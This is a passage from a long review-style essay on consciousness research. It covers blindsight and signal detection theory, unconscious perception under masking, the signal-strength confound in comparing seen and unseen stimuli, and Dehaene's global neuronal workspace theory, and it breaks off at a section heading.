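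A similar argument applies to stationary objects, which GY detects better in forced choices than in yes-or-no tests, even after allowing for his strict criterion. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) found the same difference in two macaques with damage to V1 on one side, but not when faint stimuli appeared in their normal visual field. Phillips replies that the criterion varies from trial to trial, which would make yes-or-no performance look worse than it should. Azzopardi and Cowey found some evidence of this in GY's sequence of answers.

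Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau reply to Phillips in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021). They accept that his view explains some of the studies and that some patients are partly aware of some stimuli, but argue that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than we would expect from the patient's ability to detect or distinguish things. They also object that a strict criterion could be part of perception, with the visual system letting too little through for the person to see, rather than a reluctance to say "I see it". Phillips thinks this adds an unnecessary second criterion, and that changing the question should not affect what someone sees. That last point is strong where changing the question changes the answers, but it doesn't settle the cases where the answers stay the same.

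If Michel and Lau are right about blindsight, the brain can have enough information for a good deliberate choice and still leave much of it out of awareness, as the content claim says. If Phillips is right, the loss comes later, between what people experience and what they are willing to report. Blindsight would then be closer to the overflow that Block describes in healthy people than to unconscious processing. Earl uses blindsight to show what people can't do without awareness, and it would be a bad example of that too. Patients may fail to act on what is in their blind field because they don't trust it.

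Phillips limits his case to deliberate choices and sets aside the automatic control of movement, so the evidence from reaching and grasping doesn't depend on whether he is right. DF's grip reflected widths that she could not report in any way the researchers tried, and healthy people's hands change course without their knowing. Calling consciousness "a summary of unconscious processing" is therefore too broad if it means a summary of everything the brain uses. Some of the detail goes straight to the systems that control movement and may never have been part of what people can report.

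Leaving the details of movement out of awareness would make sense if the summary is for planning. Someone who wants a drink has to decide which cup to pick up, so they need to know which one has coffee in it, but not how far apart to hold their finger and thumb.

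## How far does unconscious perception reach?

DF's grip and people's mid-reach corrections show that the brain can use widths, angles and positions that people can't report. But a summary for planning also has to draw on what things are and what they mean. To find out how much of that the brain can work out unconsciously, psychologists hide words, numbers and pictures from people's awareness and look for effects on their behaviour.

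### Hiding a stimulus

People can usually read a word that appears on a screen for 30 milliseconds if the screen then goes blank. If a row of random letters immediately replaces the word, they often say they saw only the random letters. This is called *masking*, or sandwich masking if another row also appears just before the word. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009) reviews recordings from single neurons in monkeys, which show that a mask leaves the first wave of activity through the visual areas largely intact but weakens or cuts short the activity that follows. The hidden word therefore still enters the visual system.

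Ordinary masking can hide only stimuli that last about 10 to 40 milliseconds, which may be too short for complicated processing to start. Continuous flash suppression can hide a stimulus for several seconds, according to *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression* (2018). One eye sees the stimulus while the other sees a bold pattern that changes 10 to 20 times a second.

### How to tell that someone hasn't seen it

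Researchers can ask people whether they saw the stimulus, which is a *subjective* measure of awareness. They can also use an *objective* measure, making people choose between alternatives, such as whether the hidden word was "lettuce" or "carrot", and checking whether they do better than chance.

Asking people whether they saw a light can mislead, because people differ in how sure they want to be before they say yes. In the example of GY's strict criterion, a cautious person missed 84% of the lights but was right 92% of the time when choosing between two intervals. A bold person with the same information, who says "seen" whenever the evidence is above 0, will miss only about 2% of the lights but will also report a light on half of the trials that have none. Only the cautious person seems to have unconscious perception, yet both have the same sensitivity. Sensitivity, or *d′*, is the gap between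 the average evidence with and without a light, measured in standard deviations, and here it is 2.

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, used a test that depends much less on observers' caution. Nine people saw two intervals of flickering masks and judged, for each one, whether a striped patch tilted left or right, though only one interval contained a patch. They then bet on the answer they trusted more. If they could judge the tilt with no awareness of the patch, that answer would feel the same as a guess about the interval without one, and they would bet on it only half the time.

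The results didn't show this pattern. As soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they also tended to bet on the right interval. When they were right about the tilt 75% of the time, they bet on the interval with the patch about 69% of the time. An ideal statistical observer shows a similar gap, because the bet compares two noisy intervals and the tilt judgment uses only one, so the gap needn't mean that awareness lags behind performance. The result was similar when three of the nine participants repeated the experiment with feedback, knowing that one interval was empty. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* (2024) used the same kind of test with tiny sideways shifts between two lines. It found signs of unconscious perception when unmasked lines appeared for about a millisecond or less, but no conclusive evidence.

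Peters and Lau also surveyed researchers. Of those who replied, 94% believed in subliminal perception, and 64% said that nobody had convincingly shown that people can tell stimuli apart without awareness. Their experiment tested deliberate judgments, so it doesn't rule out *subliminal priming*, in which a hidden stimulus speeds up or slows down the response to a visible one.

Objective tests avoid the problem of caution, but a score near chance doesn't prove that someone saw nothing. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes 67 experiments on whether people learn repeated layouts without knowing it. No single experiment's awareness test gave a result significantly above chance, but when Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks pooled the results, they were clearly above chance. The average test would have detected awareness only about one time in five. Objective tests can also be too strict,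 because information a person isn't aware of may lead them to guess correctly. Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, note that researchers' choice of measure depends on their theory of consciousness.

### Hidden numbers

In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press one button for numbers above 5 and another for numbers below 5. Just before each number, another number flashed for about 40 milliseconds between two masks. People responded faster when this hidden number, the *prime*, called for the same button as the visible one. Brain recordings showed that the motor cortex had begun to prepare the response the prime called for, although people were close to chance when they tried to detect the prime or tell it from a meaningless string.

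The priming is well established. Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, repeated the experiment with 18 people, who were about 11 milliseconds faster when the two numbers matched. But it may not require the brain to work out what the hidden number means. If 4 often appears as a visible number, people may learn that 4 goes with the left button. Lionel Naccache and Dehaene answered this objection in 2001 by reporting priming from numbers that participants had never had to respond to. Wilfried Kunde and colleagues then argued that people prepare responses to the numbers they expect, and that a hidden number merely triggers the prepared response.

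Zerweck and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether the priming shows that the brain held more information about the hidden number than the person was aware of. In the 1998 study, people scored 56% and 54% on the two tests of awareness. Those scores weren't significantly above chance, but only six people took one test and seven the other, with about 100 trials each. The 18 people in the new study did 256 trials each and scored 54.1%, which was significantly above chance.

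A clear effect on reaction time can also come from very weak information. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than newborn girls on average. With 3,000 of each, the difference is unmistakable, but guessing a baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55% of the time. Zerweck and colleagues treated each fast response as a guess that the two numbers matched and each slow one as a guess that they didn't. These guesses were right 55.3% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 54.1% for people's deliberate answers. When the researchers varied the prime's brightness or duration, the guesses based on reaction time were never more accurate than deliberate answers, and for easily visible primes they were less accurate.

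These results don't show that the priming was conscious. Reaction times vary for many reasons unrelated to the prime, so the brain may have registered more than they reveal. But the results remove the usual reason for believing that it did.

### Hidden pictures in brain scans

Brain scans might pick up information that reaction times miss. Stein and colleagues scanned 43 people while showing them masked faces and houses. Even when people couldn't tell faces from houses, activity in several visual areas differed between the two.

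Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, checked whether results like this show that the brain has information the person lacks. They collected 16 studies, including this one, that had inferred unconscious processing because people scored around chance and their brains responded anyway. None of the studies had directly compared the two measures. From each published result Streicher and colleagues estimated how well the brain activity distinguished the stimuli:

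d′ = t × c

Here t is the standard test statistic for the difference in brain activity. The factor c corrects for the number of participants and trials, because t grows with the amount of data. This factor also depends on how much people's sensitivity varies, which the researchers estimated from the data of Stein and colleagues. For the faces and houses, d′ was 0.08 for one of the visual areas and 0.02 for people's answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.14, so the true difference could easily be zero.

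The comparison between brain activity and people's answers covered 80 experimental conditions across the 16 studies. Brain activity was significantly more informative than people's answers in 8 conditions (10%), and less informative in 2. Chance alone would produce about 2 significant differences in each direction. The largest advantage for brain activity came from a study of only five people. A computer program using their brain activity could tell hidden faces from hidden houses 63.5% of the time, while the people themselves were at chance.

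The 10% figure could easily mislead because the other 70 conditions were inconclusive, and many had too few trials of the awareness test to detect a modest difference. The reanalysis also left out studies that relied on people's reports of what they saw. But Streicher and colleagues picked the most promising result from each study and made assumptions that favoured unconscious processing. Even the eight successes may partly reflect the method, since a program can use all the trials at once after the experiment, whereas people have to answer one trial at a time from memory.

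### Words and conflict

Many studies report that hidden words prime visible words related in meaning. But people may see part of a hidden word, such as a couple of letters, and guess the rest. Sid Kouider and Emmanuel Dupoux called this partial awareness.

Claims that people unconsciously process longer or more complicated material have often failed to replicate. Some researchers using continuous flash suppression reported that the meaning of a word or phrase affected how long it took to break through into awareness. Rabagliati, Moors and Heyman (2020), in *Can Item Effects Explain Away the Evidence for Unconscious Sound Symbolism?*, describe consistent failures to replicate this. Tal and Mudrik (2024) list other cases, including Mudrik's earlier finding that people unconsciously combine an object with the scene around it. Larger studies, one of them by Mudrik, didn't find the effect. *Unconscious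 cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) recounts two earlier booms in the field that ended when influential reviews questioned the validity of the whole subject.

Conflict adaptation is a better-supported case. When a prime calls for the wrong button, people become more careful on the next trial, so the next prime affects them less. Many theorists thought that this kind of control required awareness of the conflict. Kunde had found that the adaptation vanished when people couldn't see the primes, but Simon van Gaal and colleagues found it after shortening the pause between trials. Desender, Van Lierde and Van den Bussche (2013), in *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation*, tested it again with 56 students who had to identify a 1 or a 9. The students did the masked part first, so that they wouldn't know there were primes.

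A hidden prime changed reaction times by 20 milliseconds after a trial with a matching prime, but by only 8 after a trial with a conflicting prime. With visible primes, the effect fell from 109 milliseconds to 83. The evidence for the hidden primes is weaker than these averages suggest, because the overall pattern was no longer significant when the analysis included trials with a neutral prime, an X.

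The result also doesn't show that the whole process was unconscious. A student may notice that a response felt awkward, without knowing why, and concentrate harder on the next one. A conscious feeling of difficulty would then cause the adaptation, even though the student never consciously saw the number that caused the difficulty.

### Doing sums without awareness

The boldest claim came from Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*. In one experiment they used flash suppression to hide sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" and then showed a number for people to read aloud. People read the number faster when it was the right answer. The effect appeared for subtractions but not for additions, which is odd because addition is not usually thought to be harder.

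Shanks found a more serious problem. In an objective test, people judged whether the first digit of the hidden sum was odd or even, and 34 of the 42 scored above 50%. Sklar and colleagues excluded 25 people who either scored significantly above chance or said they had seen the sums, and reported an effect of about 15 milliseconds in the other 17.

Removing people in this way can make an effect look unconscious when it isn't. Suppose that 100 people can all see the hidden sums slightly, well enough to be right 60% of the time on the test. If the test has 40 questions, about 13 people will score 50% or less by bad luck. A researcher who keeps only those 13 will think they are influenced by the sums without being aware of them. But they saw the sums as well as everyone else did. Their low scores were partly bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the measure of the sums' influence. Statisticians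 call this regression to the mean.

Shanks then simulated the experiment with a model in which a single signal determined both how well people did on the test and how strongly the sums influenced them. The model makes unconscious arithmetic impossible, yet the simulated people who counted as "unaware" showed an effect of 10.9 milliseconds, well within the margin of error of the real result (6.9 to 23.4). The experiment would therefore probably have given much the same result if the real participants had seen the sums, though the simulation doesn't prove that they did.

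Other checks also weakened the claim. In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Moors and Hesselmann reanalysed the data, allowing for differences between the target numbers as well as between people, and found less evidence for the effect. Another group reported replicating it, but the journal retracted their paper because of a data-processing error, and the evidence for unconscious arithmetic disappeared once the group corrected it (Retraction Watch, *Can we do math unconsciously?*, 2017). The group submitted a revised version, and Tal and Mudrik cite a 2019 paper by the group alongside the original when they describe the claim as challenged. A separate claim from 2012 was that people can follow hidden instructions to do arithmetic, but Tal and Mudrik did not find that effect in two large experiments, reported in *No evidence for unconscious initiation and following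 of arithmetic rules*.

### Reasoning from a hidden word

Arithmetic might fail where simpler reasoning succeeds, but this is hard to tell by comparing studies that hide their stimuli in different ways. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, kept the masking the same and varied only what people had to do with the hidden word. Forty Polish speakers read short descriptions, such as one of a friend, Mary, who is hiring. The last word of the final sentence, such as "physicist" in "John is a physicist", appeared between masks for about 32 milliseconds. Participants then said, for example, whether they would advise Mary to hire John.

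| Decision | What the hidden word had to do | Correct answers | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Describe someone as "clever" or "stupid" | 57.9% | 187 |
| Medium | Match a stated requirement: Mary wants a physicist | 54.2% | 8.4 |
| Complex | Meet a general requirement: Mary wants someone with a science degree | 52.3% | 0.44 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the results are if people weren't simply guessing than if they were. By this measure, the evidence was very strong for simple decisions, moderate for medium ones and inconclusive for complex ones. The effect wasn't reliable for complex decisions, but the experiment doesn't show a sharp limit at inference. The scores for medium and complex decisions were so close that the data slightly favoured no difference between them. The simple decisions also used different stories from the other two, which may explain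 part of the drop.

Remiszewski and colleagues avoided the selection problem by excluding nobody. They adjusted the duration of the hidden word for each person until that person could no longer reliably tell real words from made-up ones. On that test people averaged 51.1%. In the simple condition, though, participants knew beforehand that the word would be either "clever" or "stupid", and recommending Edward for a job amounts to choosing "clever". Their 57.9% is therefore close to a forced-choice score on the hidden word's meaning, and by the objective standard a score above chance is evidence that they saw something. Asking directly which of the two words had appeared would be a better check than asking whether a word was real or made up.

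People got very little information from whatever they saw. A yes-or-no answer that is right 58% of the time carries about 0.02 bits. When the last word was visible, people were right 94% of the time, which is about 0.66 bits.

### Is there enough for a summary?

In a debate with Block, Phillips argues that the existence of unconscious perception is still an open question. His claim is about perception by the person as a whole, in which what is perceived is available to guide the person's actions, and not about every response of the visual system. His view still allows the early stages of vision to process a great deal outside awareness.

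Beyond those stages, the safest claim is that a hidden stimulus can influence a response that someone is already prepared to make. A hidden word's meaning probably has a small influence too, but this is hard to separate from the effects of partial awareness. There is no good evidence that people can read hidden phrases or do hidden sums, and it is uncertain whether they can reason from a hidden word.

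The lossy-summary idea mostly concerns things people see, so limits on the processing of unseen stimuli are not a serious problem for it. Someone who reads "physicist" on a clear screen is aware of the word and perhaps of its meaning, but not of how their brain told the letters apart or found the meaning. Masking experiments can't measure how rich that processing is, because the mask cuts much of it short. Better evidence comes from clearly visible stimuli. In the uniformity illusion, for example, the tilt aftereffect depended on the real patterns rather than the uniform pattern people saw.

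Masking experiments bear on the claim about what awareness is for. If masked words can influence simple decisions but not reasoning, perhaps the brain needs awareness to carry a result from one step of reasoning to the next. But a signal as weak as 0.02 bits would be a poor basis for reasoning whether or not anyone was aware of it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare seen and unseen stimuli that the brain has equally good information about.

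## What changes when the same information becomes conscious?

Most experiments on what awareness adds compare a stimulus that people saw with one they didn't. The two usually also differ in *signal strength*, which is how easily a person can tell the stimulus apart from others. A stronger signal would help with many tasks whether or not the person was aware of it, so people may do better with seen stimuli because of the signal rather than awareness (the signal-strength confound).

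Suppose an experimenter flashes two arrows and asks whether they point the same way. People get each arrow's direction right 92% of the time when the arrows are clear, and 56% of the time when a mask hides them and they have to guess. Even if people combine the two directions perfectly, they will be right about the pair 85% of the time with clear arrows (0.92² + 0.08², because two errors cancel out) and only 51% of the time with hidden ones. The ability to compare arrows would seem to vanish without awareness, even though people combined the directions equally well in both cases. For the same reason, Tal and Mudrik's failure to find signs of people following hidden instructions doesn't show that following instructions requires awareness.

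Matthias Michel made this problem central to a 2026 article, *Consciousness Doesn't Do That*. The philosopher Schwitzgebel criticised the argument in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), and Michel replied in the comments. Michel gives the example of an experimenter who studies visual consciousness by asking people to close their eyes on some trials, which would make every visual ability seem to depend on consciousness. He thinks many masking experiments make nearly the same mistake, because the mask leaves people with useless vision. He says it would be easy to design an experiment that found no unconscious Pavlovian conditioning, which is learning in which one event comes to signal another, by making the stimulus barely visible and following it with a strong mask. Yet there is good evidence that such conditioning occurs.

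### Matching what people can do

The usual remedy is *performance matching*. Researchers ask people a direct question about the stimulus, such as whether a striped patch tilts left or right, and adjust the contrast until they answer equally well in two conditions. If people still report seeing the patch more often in one condition, a difference between the conditions on another task is unlikely to come from poorer information about the tilt. Fahrenfort (2025) lists four studies in which people performed equally well but reported different experiences, including one by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham and one of the blindsight patient GY.

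Showing the same stimulus every time and sorting the trials into "seen" and "unseen" does not keep the information in the brain the same. The brain's response to an identical flash varies from moment to moment, and people tend to report seeing the flashes that happened to produce a stronger response.

Schwitzgebel objects that matching may remove part of what researchers want to study. Someone who wants to know whether height helps in basketball should not compare only people with equally long bones, because being tall is mostly a matter of having long bones. Michel and Lau accept this about height, but argue that signal strength and consciousness are different things because they vary separately in blindsight. Schwitzgebel answers that height and bone length also vary separately, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night. A study that compared the same players'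 morning and evening games would hold bone length constant and miss nearly all the effect of height.

Whether signal strength is like bone length depends on what consciousness is. If being conscious of a stimulus means that information about it is widely available in the brain, including to the processes that distinguish stimuli, then the ability to distinguish stimuli may be part of being conscious of them. Lau replied that the gap in blindsight is much larger than a centimetre of height, because patients deny seeing stimuli that they judge correctly 80–90% of the time. Michel conceded that exact matching might be too strict a requirement on this view, but argued that differences in the signal *before* it becomes widely available would still be a confound.

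If Schwitzgebel is right, a matched comparison will underestimate the effect of awareness, so finding no difference is only weak evidence that awareness has no effect. A difference that remains after matching would be even stronger evidence that it does.

The unconscious condition in matched experiments may never be truly unconscious. The editorial *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* argues that when researchers use a graded scale of visibility instead of "seen" and "unseen", people do better than chance only if they are at least minimally aware of the stimulus. If so, matched experiments compare more awareness with less, and they can show what accompanies greater awareness but not what the brain does without any.

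Few experiments come close to meeting these demands. In *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, Thorat and Chopra (2026) looked for studies that tested whether awareness of a particular thing changes how people use information about it, and that made it unlikely that signal strength alone explained the result. Their search, which was not exhaustive, found only three main cases.

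### Motion too faint to ignore

In the first case, the signals differ in strength, and the weaker one has the larger effect. In *Greater disruption due to failure of inhibitory control on an ambiguous distractor* (Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe, 2006), people picked out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. The researchers varied the percentage of dots that moved in the same direction. People did well when no dots moved together and much worse when 5% did. When 20% did, the impairment was no longer detectable.

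In a separate test, people could judge the direction of stronger motion but did no better than chance at 5%. An earlier experiment with a very similar display found that people did not even detect motion at 5%. When Tsushima and colleagues dimmed the dots, people needed a higher percentage to see the direction, and the worst disruption also occurred at a higher percentage. The disruption therefore depended on the limit of what people could see rather than on a particular physical stimulus. Brain scans suggested that faint motion was suppressed less than visible motion. It produced more activity in the visual cortex and less in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to suppress distractions.

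Signal strength could still explain this result, though not simply because weak signals do less. Suppose that motion distracts people in proportion to its strength, and that a control system removes 90% of the distraction once the strength passes 10. A signal of 5 would then lower performance by 5 points, and a signal of 20 would lower it by only 2. People might also become aware of the motion at a strength of about 10 without their awareness switching on the control system. Thorat and Chopra make this point themselves, and therefore describe the link between awareness and control as an association.

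Later results are mixed. *Performance Dip in Motor Response* (2012) found a similar effect when people pressed buttons according to the colour of moving dots and ignored their direction. Faint motion that conflicted with the correct response impaired performance the most. The frontal areas involved help prepare movements, and are not the prefrontal area implicated in the original study. If awareness helps people control distractions, it may do so through different circuits in different tasks.

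Rowe, Tsuchiya and Garrido (2020), in *Detecting (Un)seen Change*, recorded brain activity while students watched for repeated letters, with either 5% or 50% of the background dots moving together. Follow-up tests confirmed that the students could see the stronger motion but not the weaker. Their sensitivity and speed on the letter task did not differ between the two conditions, and they caught fewer repeats with the visible motion, the reverse of what Tsushima and colleagues' result would predict. This was not a direct replication, because the letter task was different and the dots changed direction every few seconds, which may have drawn attention when people could see it. The study also had no condition without coherent motion, so it is unclear whether either kind was distracting. Still, faint motion evidently doesn't always disrupt a task more than visible motion does.

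### Trying to do the opposite

People can use information that they aren't aware of, but perhaps they can't use it to avoid the response it prompts. Exclusion tasks test this. In the psychologist Larry Jacoby's version, an experimenter flashes a word such as "table", then shows the letters "tab" and asks people to complete them with any word except the one that flashed. Someone who saw the word can write "tablet". If the flash was too brief for people to consciously see the word, they tend to write "table" more often than if it had never appeared.

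This is more informative than a score at chance. People with no information about the word would write "table" at the ordinary rate, so writing it more often means that they processed the word and failed to exclude it. It doesn't prove that they were unaware of the word. A person may have half seen it but not trusted the impression enough to exclude the word, which is similar to how Phillips explains GY's errors when GY had to say where a striped patch had *not* appeared.

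GY's result is also poor evidence about what awareness adds, as Thorat and Chopra explain. He could follow the instruction in his normal visual field, while his errors in the blind field became more common as the contrast rose. But the two fields weren't matched for accuracy. When he only had to locate the patch, he was right 95% of the time in the normal field and 64% in the blind one. *The nature of blindsight* describes his performance on the exclusion task as at chance, but at high contrast it was worse than chance.

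Similar results come from people with normal vision. Ben-Haim and colleagues flashed a cue for 17 milliseconds and told participants to respond to the location opposite it. Participants scored below chance when they said they were unaware of the cue and above chance when they were more aware of it. McCormick told people that a target would usually appear opposite a cue. When they reported seeing the cue, they identified targets faster on the opposite side, and when they didn't, they were faster on the same side as the cue. Neither experiment matched the strength of the signal between seen and unseen trials, so the cue may simply have registered more strongly when people saw it.

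Lin and Murray's study suggests that people can also learn to resist a cue they see. When cues kept appearing in one place, masked, invisible cues continued to speed up responses there, but visible ones did not. Once the cues stopped, people who had seen them responded more slowly at that place, as if they had learned to suppress it. But the visible and masked cues looked different, and the masked group included only participants who had not scored significantly above chance, a kind of selection that can make conscious influence look unconscious.

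The studies have different weaknesses but agree fairly well, and together they make control of attention the best-supported benefit of awareness.

### Knowing when an answer is right

Navindra Persaud and colleagues matched performance directly in a 2011 study of GY. He saw two striped patches, one vertical and one horizontal, and judged whether the vertical one was above or below the other. The researchers used much fainter patches in his normal field, so that he did about equally well in both. After each answer he could bet on being right or take a 50:50 gamble on a coin flip. On separate blocks of trials, he reported whether he had seen the patches. Thorat and Chopra give these results:

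| | Normal field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Reported seeing the patches | 43% | 3% |
| Bet on his own answer | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation between betting and being right | 0.52 | 0.30 |

He bet about equally often in the two fields, so he wasn't simply more timid in the blind one, but his bets there were a poorer guide to whether he was right. If the correlations are the standard kind for pairs of yes-or-no outcomes, they imply that he bet on about 80% of his right answers in the normal field and 76% in the blind field, but on about 22% of his wrong answers in the normal field and 42% in the blind field.

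The gap remained even when the researchers restricted the contrasts so that he was more accurate in the blind field (0.45 against 0.25). This is the clearest evidence that two signals can be equally good for making a choice but not for judging whether it was right. However, it comes from one man, whose brain had decades to adapt to an injury. Peters and Lau, by contrast, found that healthy people could bet usefully as soon as they could judge a patch's tilt better than chance.

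Vlassova and colleagues found a pattern similar to GY's in healthy people. Extra motion, hidden by flash suppression, improved people's decisions without detectably improving their judgments of which decisions were right. The hidden motion always came after the visible motion, though, and people may give late evidence less weight when judging their confidence. The experiment also didn't compare hidden evidence with equally good visible evidence.

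Even in GY's case, it is hard to say whether awareness or better self-evaluation comes first. Yoshida and Isa mention a proposal by Ko and Lau that GY's reluctance to say "yes" could result from impaired metacognition, the ability to judge one's own mental states, because his injury may have damaged his ability to assess his own visual signals. On that view, better self-evaluation would help produce awareness, or at least reports of it, rather than result from it. His bias towards "no" disappeared when researchers told him to guess whenever he was unsure.

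### Binding without awareness

In the remaining case, awareness seems to make no difference. To remember a vertical patch on the left, the brain has to connect "vertical" with "left". In 2015, Keizer and colleagues tested whether the brain could do this for a patch that people didn't see.

Participants saw two patches in turn and reported only the orientation of the second. Suppose the first was vertical and on the left, and the second is horizontal and on the left. If the brain has linked "vertical" with "left", the repeated location will bring back the wrong orientation and slow the response. Responses should be faster when both features repeat or both change. The researchers masked the first patch either weakly or strongly, and set the strong mask for each person so that they detected the patch only at chance.

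A partial match slowed responses by 8.6 milliseconds with the weak mask and 5.8 with the strong one. Each effect was significant on a one-sided test, but the difference between them was not. The signal-strength confound matters less here, because a weaker signal would make the effect harder to find. But an effect this small is fragile. When Keizer and colleagues put back participants who had done badly on the main task, the overall binding effect remained, but it was no longer significant for either mask alone. They also excluded people who could detect the hidden patch in a later test, which leaves some room for the selection problem that undermined the claim about hidden sums. The experiment is fairly good evidence that simple binding can happen without awareness, but it can't show that awareness makes no difference to binding.

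### One function or several

Thorat and Chopra also list some less certain benefits. People who noticed that they had failed to hold back a button press did better the next time the same letter came up than people who hadn't noticed. In another study, people who had to look away from a target did better on the trial after a mistake they acknowledged, but they made immediate corrections more often after mistakes they didn't report. Acknowledged mistakes involved larger eye movements, so the brain probably had more information about them, and the improvement may have come from the size of the mistake rather than from noticing it.

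These benefits are varied enough that consciousness may not have a single function. Ludwig (2023), in *The functions of consciousness in visual processing*, calls this view *functional pluralism*. On this view, consciousness may do different things in vision, emotion and social life. Within vision alone, Ludwig proposes that it helps people extract meaning from complicated images, locate things more precisely in space and time, and combine information across larger areas and longer periods. None of these functions has to be present in every conscious experience.

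Shepherd and Bayne add that being awake, seeing a colour and feeling that a task is effortful are different aspects of consciousness, which may affect different abilities. The feeling of effort might matter for switching tasks, for example, but not for finding a red cup. Awareness may interfere with the immediate corrections.

Ludwig's list for vision hardly overlaps with Thorat and Chopra's, mainly because Ludwig compares conscious vision with what the brain can do under flash suppression or with damage to the visual cortex. Both conditions usually weaken the signal. Ludwig recognises this problem in a footnote and mentions matching as a remedy, but the proposed functions remain uncertain until someone tests them with matched signals. Pluralism is plausible, and the motor version of the faint-motion experiment, with its different frontal areas, fits it well. But it is hard to refute, because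 failing to find one function does not rule out the others.

### Would a summary give these benefits?

If consciousness is a summary used for planning, that would explain the attention results. People can decide to ignore moving dots, or to look away from a cue, only if the dots or the cue appear in the summary of the scene that they plan with. Information outside that summary can still pull their attention or their hand, but they can't plan around it.

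This explanation requires the information to be available to the planner, but it would work just as well if the planner had every detail. None of these experiments varied how much detail was lost on the way to awareness, so they support the idea that conscious access has a function but don't show that it needs to be lossy.

Self-evaluation fits the summary idea less easily. To help GY bet well, the summary would have to include some indication of confidence, and his blind field could be supplying answers without a reliable one. Theories that awareness depends on the brain assessing its own perceptual signals predict his betting more directly, since poor assessment would reduce both awareness and the quality of his bets. The theory that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention was designed to explain why people control attention better when they are aware of what they are attending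 to. Thorat and Chopra suggest that the self-assessment and the attention model could both belong to a more general system that models the brain's own processing. Such a model is a different kind of summary from a short description of the world.

The survival of simple binding doesn't favour any of these accounts. Each allows the brain to process a great deal without awareness.

The summary idea's more distinctive prediction is about planning several steps ahead, which none of the experiments in the review asked people to do. Most used trials of a few seconds, and Thorat and Chopra point out that small benefits could add up over longer activities. Researchers could test the prediction with the maze task by setting the contrast of the obstacles so that someone like GY located them equally well in his normal and blind fields, then asking him to plan a route of several moves before starting.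 If his routes avoided only the obstacles in the normal field, a weaker signal would be a much less likely explanation than it is for a masked obstacle.

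## How would a global workspace produce the summary?

In the 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, Stanislas Dehaene compares consciousness to an agency such as the FBI, which condenses a great deal of raw data into a single brief so that the president can make a decision. Dehaene's theory of how the brain does this, the *global neuronal workspace*, explains in detail how one piece of information becomes available to the whole brain, but in much less detail how that information is condensed.

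### From Baars's model to neurons

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the original model in the late 1980s. The brain has many specialised processors working at the same time, such as those that recognise faces or keep track of where things are. At any moment, one coalition of processors sends its output to a *global workspace*. The workspace can hold very little, but its content goes to all the other processors, and that content is what the person is conscious of.

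In his 2026 Collège de France lecture *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, Dehaene asks why a driver can be aware of the low-fuel light when the car is not. The car's signal that the tank is nearly empty does little more than switch on the light. A driver who notices the light can mention it to a passenger, work out how far the car will go, remember a cheap petrol station and decide to skip a detour.

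From 1998 onwards, Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache worked out how neurons could do this. For the driver, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Specialised processors analyse the light, the road and the radio in parallel, without awareness.
2. Several of the results could enter the workspace. They compete, because the neurons that represent one content inhibit those that represent the others.
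3. Attention favours one of them. Signals from higher areas of the brain amplify the activity that represents the light.
4. If this activity passes a threshold, it *ignites*. Neurons in the higher and the visual areas excite each other, and the activity rises suddenly and keeps itself going.
5. Neurons with long-range connections broadcast the content, so that the processors for speech, memory and planning can all use it.
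6. While the light occupies the workspace, nothing else can enter, and other contents have to wait or fade away. This is the *serial bottleneck*.

The workspace is spread across multiple brain areas. Dehaene attributes it to large neurons with long connections, which are especially well developed in the prefrontal cortex. Anatomists who traced connections in macaque brains found direct links between 66% of all pairs of cortical areas and 92% of pairs within a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

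Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, postulate that this global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". They identify consciousness with availability, so a workspace that could hold a whole scene in full detail would also count as conscious. The real workspace's limited capacity is a reason to expect its contents to be short, but it isn't what makes them conscious.

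### What the simulations show

The first simulation, in 1998, modelled the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Reading is easier than naming colours, so people tend to answer "blue" when they see the word "blue" in green ink. In the network, workspace units amplified the colour processor and suppressed the word processor. These units were active while the network searched for a way to do the task and while the task still took effort, and became less active as it became routine.

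Later simulations concentrated on ignition. A made-up example shows why feedback creates a threshold. Suppose a group of neurons adds 80 units of feedback to its own activity whenever that activity is above 10. An input of 9 produces an activity of 9, which disappears when the input does. An input of 11 produces an activity of 11, which feedback raises to 91. When the input ends, the activity stays at 80 and could continue indefinitely. In a more realistic network, it would end when the neurons tired or a competing content inhibited them.

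In 2003 Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux simulated individual neurons in a hierarchy of four areas. Fast connections carried signals up and slower ones carried feedback down. The upward activity grew steadily with the strength of the stimulus, but the later ignition was all-or-nothing. A second stimulus could fail to ignite if it arrived while the first was igniting. A 2005 model also ignited without any stimulus, and this spontaneous activity could block a real stimulus, much as someone lost in thought may not hear a question. A 2025 model used the actual connections of the monkey brain and correctly predicted how the ratio of two kinds of receptor differs between brain regions.

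The simulations show that the theory's parts would work together as intended, but they can't show that an ignited network is aware of anything. They also do little to explain the summarising, because the Stroop network began with processors that already represented "blue" and "green" and only selected which of them should control the response.

### Subliminal, preconscious and conscious

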